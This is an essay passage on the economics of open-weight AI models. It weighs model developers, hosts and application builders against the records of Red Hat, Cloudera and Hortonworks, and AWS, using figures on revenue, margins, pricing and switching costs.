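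Red Hat even sponsored CentOS, a free and nearly identical version. Many companies still paid for a subscription, because a failed payment system can cost a bank far more, and because a software supplier may refuse to help with a problem on a system it hasn't certified. Red Hat later made free copies harder to produce. It announced in 2020 that it would end CentOS in its old form, and in 2023 it stopped giving non-customers the exact source code of its business version.

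Red Hat's revenue was $3.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in February 2019, and 88% of it came from subscriptions. The company spent $668.5 million, about a fifth of its revenue, on research and development. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, research and overheads, was 15.2% (Red Hat, 2019). Customers therefore paid enough to cover support, overheads and the development of the next version, and the business was sustainable without help from investors.

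IBM completed its $34 billion purchase of Red Hat in July 2019, paying about 10 times Red Hat's annual revenue and 78 times its net profit. Red Hat (2018) described the deal as a way to make IBM the leading seller of "hybrid" cloud, which combines a customer's own machines with rented ones. IBM (2019) expected the deal to add about two percentage points a year to its own growth. These expected benefits to IBM make the price an imperfect measure of what a support business is worth.

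### Levine's argument that nobody would repeat it

Peter Levine, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, had run XenSource, a company built on free software. In *Why There Will Never Be Another Red Hat* (2014), he argued that a company selling support for software anyone can get offers little that its rivals lack, so it can't charge much and has less to spend on development than a company like Microsoft or Oracle.

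Levine argues that popularity makes this worse because it attracts bigger companies that want to use the code themselves. Every major software and hardware company used XenSource's code, and almost none paid. A company that doesn't employ most of a project's programmers also has trouble controlling where the project goes, and someone else may fork it. Levine advised founders to combine free components with something of their own and sell the result as a service.

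Levine underrated Red Hat, whose revenue more than doubled in the next five years and whose research budget was evidently large enough. He was more accurate about its imitators. MongoDB became a big company, but it earned most of its money from its own cloud service, much as he recommended. His firm invests in companies of that kind, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but the Hadoop companies soon provided a good example of his point.

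### Hortonworks and Cloudera

Hadoop spreads data, and the work of analysing it, across thousands of ordinary computers. Hortonworks gave away all of its software and sold support and training. Cloudera sold subscriptions that also included some tools of its own. Hortonworks went public in late 2014, and its shares fell from nearly $28 in April 2015 to $9.90 in March 2017, according to Fortune (2017). In 2017 it lost about $204 million on revenue of $262 million.

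The table shows Cloudera's results, which include Hortonworks from January 2019, when the two companies merged. The first row comes from Fortune, the next two from StorageNewsletter (2020), and the last from Cloudera's annual accounts.

| Fiscal year ended | Revenue | Net loss | Loss per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $261 million | $187 million | $72 |
| January 2019 | $480 million | $193 million | $40 |
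| January 2020 | $794 million | $337 million | $42 |
| January 2021 | $869 million | $163 million | $19 |

Revenue jumped in the year to January 2020 mostly because of the merger. Annualised recurring revenue grew by only 11%. In 2021, the private equity firms KKR and Clayton, Dubilier & Rice bought Cloudera for $5.3 billion. The 2018 merger agreement had valued the combined company at $5.2 billion, so shareholders had gained almost nothing in more than two years. The buyers paid about six times annual revenue, compared with ten times for Red Hat.

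Cloud companies were partly to blame. Amazon had rented out Hadoop by the hour since 2009, and in April 2014 it cut the price of that service by 27–61%, according to ITPro's *AWS makes further price cuts in cloud storage war*. Customers could also keep their data in Amazon's storage and avoid buying and managing servers for Hadoop. Cloudera named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as rivals when it went public. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that Cloudera and Hortonworks had merged to compete better with the public clouds.

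But Cloudera still sold its subscriptions for well above cost, despite its cloud rivals. Cloudera (2019) reported a gross margin of 88% on subscriptions for the year to January 2019, excluding share-based pay. That left about $358 million of its $406 million in subscription revenue. Since it still lost $193 million, it must have spent roughly $550 million on sales, development and everything else. Some of this was share-based pay, which doesn't use cash, and Cloudera's operations brought in more cash than they used that year.

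At that margin and with the same costs, Cloudera would have needed about $625 million in subscription revenue to break even, 54% more than it had. At the following year's growth rate of 11%, reaching that level would have taken more than four years.

Cloudera and Hortonworks also competed with each other, and each paid its own engineers and salespeople to sell much the same free software. The merger took Cloudera's workforce from 1,648 to 2,947 in a year, and the salespeople had to learn each other's products, The Register (2019) reported. So the early losses probably came mainly from the two companies' spending to win customers. Cloud rivals seem more to blame for the later slow growth, which left Cloudera unable to outgrow its costs.

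### How AWS cut prices and kept its margin

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, charged 15 cents a month to store a gigabyte when it launched its S3 storage service in 2006. Storage prices fell 12% a year from 2009 to 2013 and 25% a year from 2014 to 2016, according to NBER's *Explosive Growth and Plummeting Prices in the Cloud* (2018), which credits the faster decline to competition from Microsoft and Google. In April 2014, AWS cut S3's price by an average of 51%, a day after Google announced cuts of its own. The price of processing fell more slowly, by about half between 2009 and 2016, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing*.

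Price cuts then became rarer. FinOps Weekly's *The Cloud's New Normal* reports that AWS announced 107 price reductions between 2006 and 2021, but that S3's standard price has started at 2.3 cents since December 2016. Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis found in *Cloudspecs* that AWS hasn't lowered the standard hourly price of any type of rented server since 2018.

AWS's margin rose during and after the price war. The 2025 figures below come from Amazon (2026), the latest quarter from Amazon's October results, and the rest from its annual reports.

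| Period | Sales | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.6 billion | $0.5 billion | 10% |
| 2016 | $12.2 billion | $3.1 billion | 25% |
| 2020 | $45.4 billion | $13.5 billion | 30% |
| 2023 | $90.8 billion | $24.6 billion | 27% |
| 2025 | $128.7 billion | $45.6 billion | 35% |
| July–September 2026 | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 39% |

Cheaper hardware explains much of the early pattern, because AWS's margin could rise as long as its costs fell faster than its prices. In *Dropping Prices Again*, AWS listed cheaper hardware, more efficient operations and lower power use among the reasons for its price cuts.

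Hardware improvements are a poor explanation for the high margins since then. Steinert and colleagues found that the processing power a dollar buys at AWS roughly tripled in ten years, whereas the old pace of doubling every two years would have multiplied it by 32. AMD's server processors improved just as slowly for companies that bought them outright. AWS therefore seems to have passed most of the modest gains on to customers through newer types of server. It may earn more on its older types, because it can keep charging the same price after recovering the cost of the machines.

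Scale lowers AWS's costs in other ways. If AWS had to spend $2 billion a year on engineering regardless of its size, that would have been 43% of its sales in 2014 and less than 2% in 2025. A company that big can also design its own processors. Steinert and colleagues estimate that without Amazon's processors, the tripling would have been closer to a doubling. But Microsoft and Google are huge too, so scale alone doesn't explain why competition hasn't forced AWS to pass these savings on to customers.

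Smaller clouds charge as little as a fifth of what the big three charge for ordinary rented servers, yet AWS keeps growing. Suppose a company pays AWS $1 million a year, including $200,000 for ordinary servers. It would save $160,000 by moving those servers to a cloud that charges a fifth as much. The other $800,000 pays for databases, security tools and other services that work together and that a small cloud may not offer. Because AWS sells the whole bundle, it risks losing only a small part of the company's spending by charging more for servers.

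To leave completely, the company would have to rewrite software that depends on Amazon's services. If that took ten engineers a year, at $200,000 each, it would cost $2 million. Even if the move halved its bill, the company would need four years to recover that money. Since 2024, AWS has waived the fee it used to charge departing customers for moving their data out, so rewriting software is probably the bigger obstacle now.

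AWS doesn't publish profits for each service, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the 39% comes from each cause. The price gap with smaller clouds suggests that bundling and switching costs account for a lot of it. Bertrand's model predicts a price war between as few as two sellers if they sell the same thing, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out similar servers inside very different bundles.

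### The three precedents beside open-weight models

| | Red Hat | Hadoop companies | AWS | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an extra unit | Almost nothing, plus support | Almost nothing, plus support | Servers and power | Chips and power for every token |
| Who pays for development | Many companies, including Red Hat | Cloudera, Hortonworks and big users such as Yahoo | Amazon, from its cloud sales | Usually one developer per model, often with investors' money |
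| Outside contributions | Much of the code | Much of the code | Free software that AWS builds on | Serving software and adapted versions, but little goes back into the original weights |
| Speed of ageing | About ten years of support per version | Several years | Years for a service | Months for a leading model |
| Switching costs | High where other software needs certification | High for stored data and existing programs | High | Low for plain tokens, higher for agents and custom models |
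| Who controls distribution | Red Hat, with hardware makers and clouds | The two companies at first, then increasingly the clouds | Amazon | Hosts, clouds and routers, plus developers' own APIs |

### Developers

Red Hat is a poor precedent for developers of open-weight models because it never had to fund Linux's development by itself. It took components from many independent projects, and companies that fixed a fault usually shared the fix. But when Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further, it kept the improved weights to itself.

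Red Hat could therefore keep its research budget to a fifth of its revenue, while Z.ai spent more than twice its revenue on research in the first half of 2026. Z.ai would need about 11 times as much revenue to match Red Hat's ratio without changing its research budget.

The difference is even bigger because models go out of date faster. If a version of Red Hat's Linux cost $500 million to develop and sold for ten years, it would have to earn about $4 million a month to recover that cost, while a model that cost the same and led for four months would have to earn $125 million a month. Red Hat's customers also paid to keep the same system running safely for years, whereas a model's users mostly want the next model, which they can get from another developer.

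Several companies could share the cost of training a free model, as companies share the work on Linux. If ten hosts each paid $50 million towards a $500 million model, each would need to earn back only its own share. But an eleventh host could download the weights for free and charge less than the other ten. Linux has free riders too, but a company can contribute to it by fixing a fault that affects its own customers, which costs far less than $50 million.

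Hadoop looks like the closer comparison for a developer with no other business, because cloud companies can sell the models it gives away. Developers have lower gross margins than Cloudera did. For each $100 of sales, Cloudera had up to $88 left for research and overheads, while Z.ai had $26. But demand for models is growing much faster than demand for Hadoop was. Moonshot's annualised revenue rose roughly tenfold between March and August 2026, so it doesn't yet face the slow growth that held Cloudera back.

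### Hosts

In his interview with Eastwood, Nagle compared companies that run open models to Red Hat because they handle concerns such as uptime and security for their customers. The comparison is fair, and it fits hosts much better than developers. Like Red Hat, a host can charge for making a free product dependable. It also gets new models without paying to train them, as Red Hat got much of its code from others.

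However, hosts have nothing that keeps customers as effectively as Red Hat's certification. A bank that ran Oracle's database on Red Hat's Linux needed Oracle's approval to switch operating systems safely, but customers who buy GLM-5.3 from one host can test the same model at another within days. Custom models make it harder for customers to leave, especially if the host, like Fireworks, doesn't let them take the weights with them.

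A host's costs are much more like AWS's, since both need more machines to serve more customers. AWS's precedent is encouraging for hosts that sell other services around the model. Hosts that sell only tokens are more like the small clouds that charge a fifth of AWS's price for a server, which may survive but don't have AWS's margins.

AWS may be in the best position to repeat its own success, this time with open models. It now sells GLM-5.3 as well as Kimi K3 on Bedrock, and Amazon reported in October that Bedrock's token volume had grown nearly 17-fold in a year. Specialist hosts have to compete with the big clouds, as Cloudera did. Cloudera was unprofitable even with an 88% margin, and the hosts' margins of 45–50% leave them much less to spend on salespeople and engineers. Cloudera's experience is probably more relevant to them than Red Hat's.

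### Application builders

Builders take a free component, add something customers can't download elsewhere, and sell the finished service, as Levine told founders to do in 2014. His examples, Facebook and GitHub, both used free software without having to make money from the software itself. Airbnb's use of Qwen fits this pattern almost exactly.

The comparison is weaker for a builder like Cursor, which pays for tokens with every request. Outsiders also kept improving GitHub's free components, while a downloaded model stays the same.

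AWS's experience suggests that a builder can keep customers who have put their records and daily work into its product, even when a rival charges less. But AWS had years to build those ties before rivals caught up, and coding tools have had much less time.

### The companies nobody remembers

Red Hat and AWS are well known because they succeeded, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose 100 companies sell support, certification and updates for free software, and five of them last. Someone who studies only those five may conclude that they lasted because they sold these services, even though the other 95 sold them too.

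Levine lists companies that tried to follow Red Hat, including MySQL, XenSource, SugarCRM and Revolution Analytics. Larger companies bought several of them. A sale can reward founders very well, as XenSource's did, without showing that the business could have lasted on its own. MySQL's database remained popular, so the software's success is also poor evidence of the company's.

HP closed its public cloud in 2016 and Cisco closed its own in 2017, although both companies were rich and could buy the same kinds of servers as Amazon. A company deciding in 2012 whether to enter the cloud market should have estimated its margin by averaging AWS's results with those of the companies that gave up, even if it had correctly predicted how much the market would grow.

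The Hadoop companies correct some of this bias, because they had subscriptions, support teams and a popular free product and still lost money. But they are also famous, for failing, and three famous cases aren't enough to estimate how often this kind of business works. The cases also aren't independent, since some of the customers Cloudera failed to win went to AWS.

The same caution applies to today's hosts. Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten grew large enough for analysts to estimate their revenue and margins. An average of these surviving hosts' margins leaves out OctoAI, which sold access to open models in the same market until Nvidia bought it in 2024 and shut down its service within weeks.
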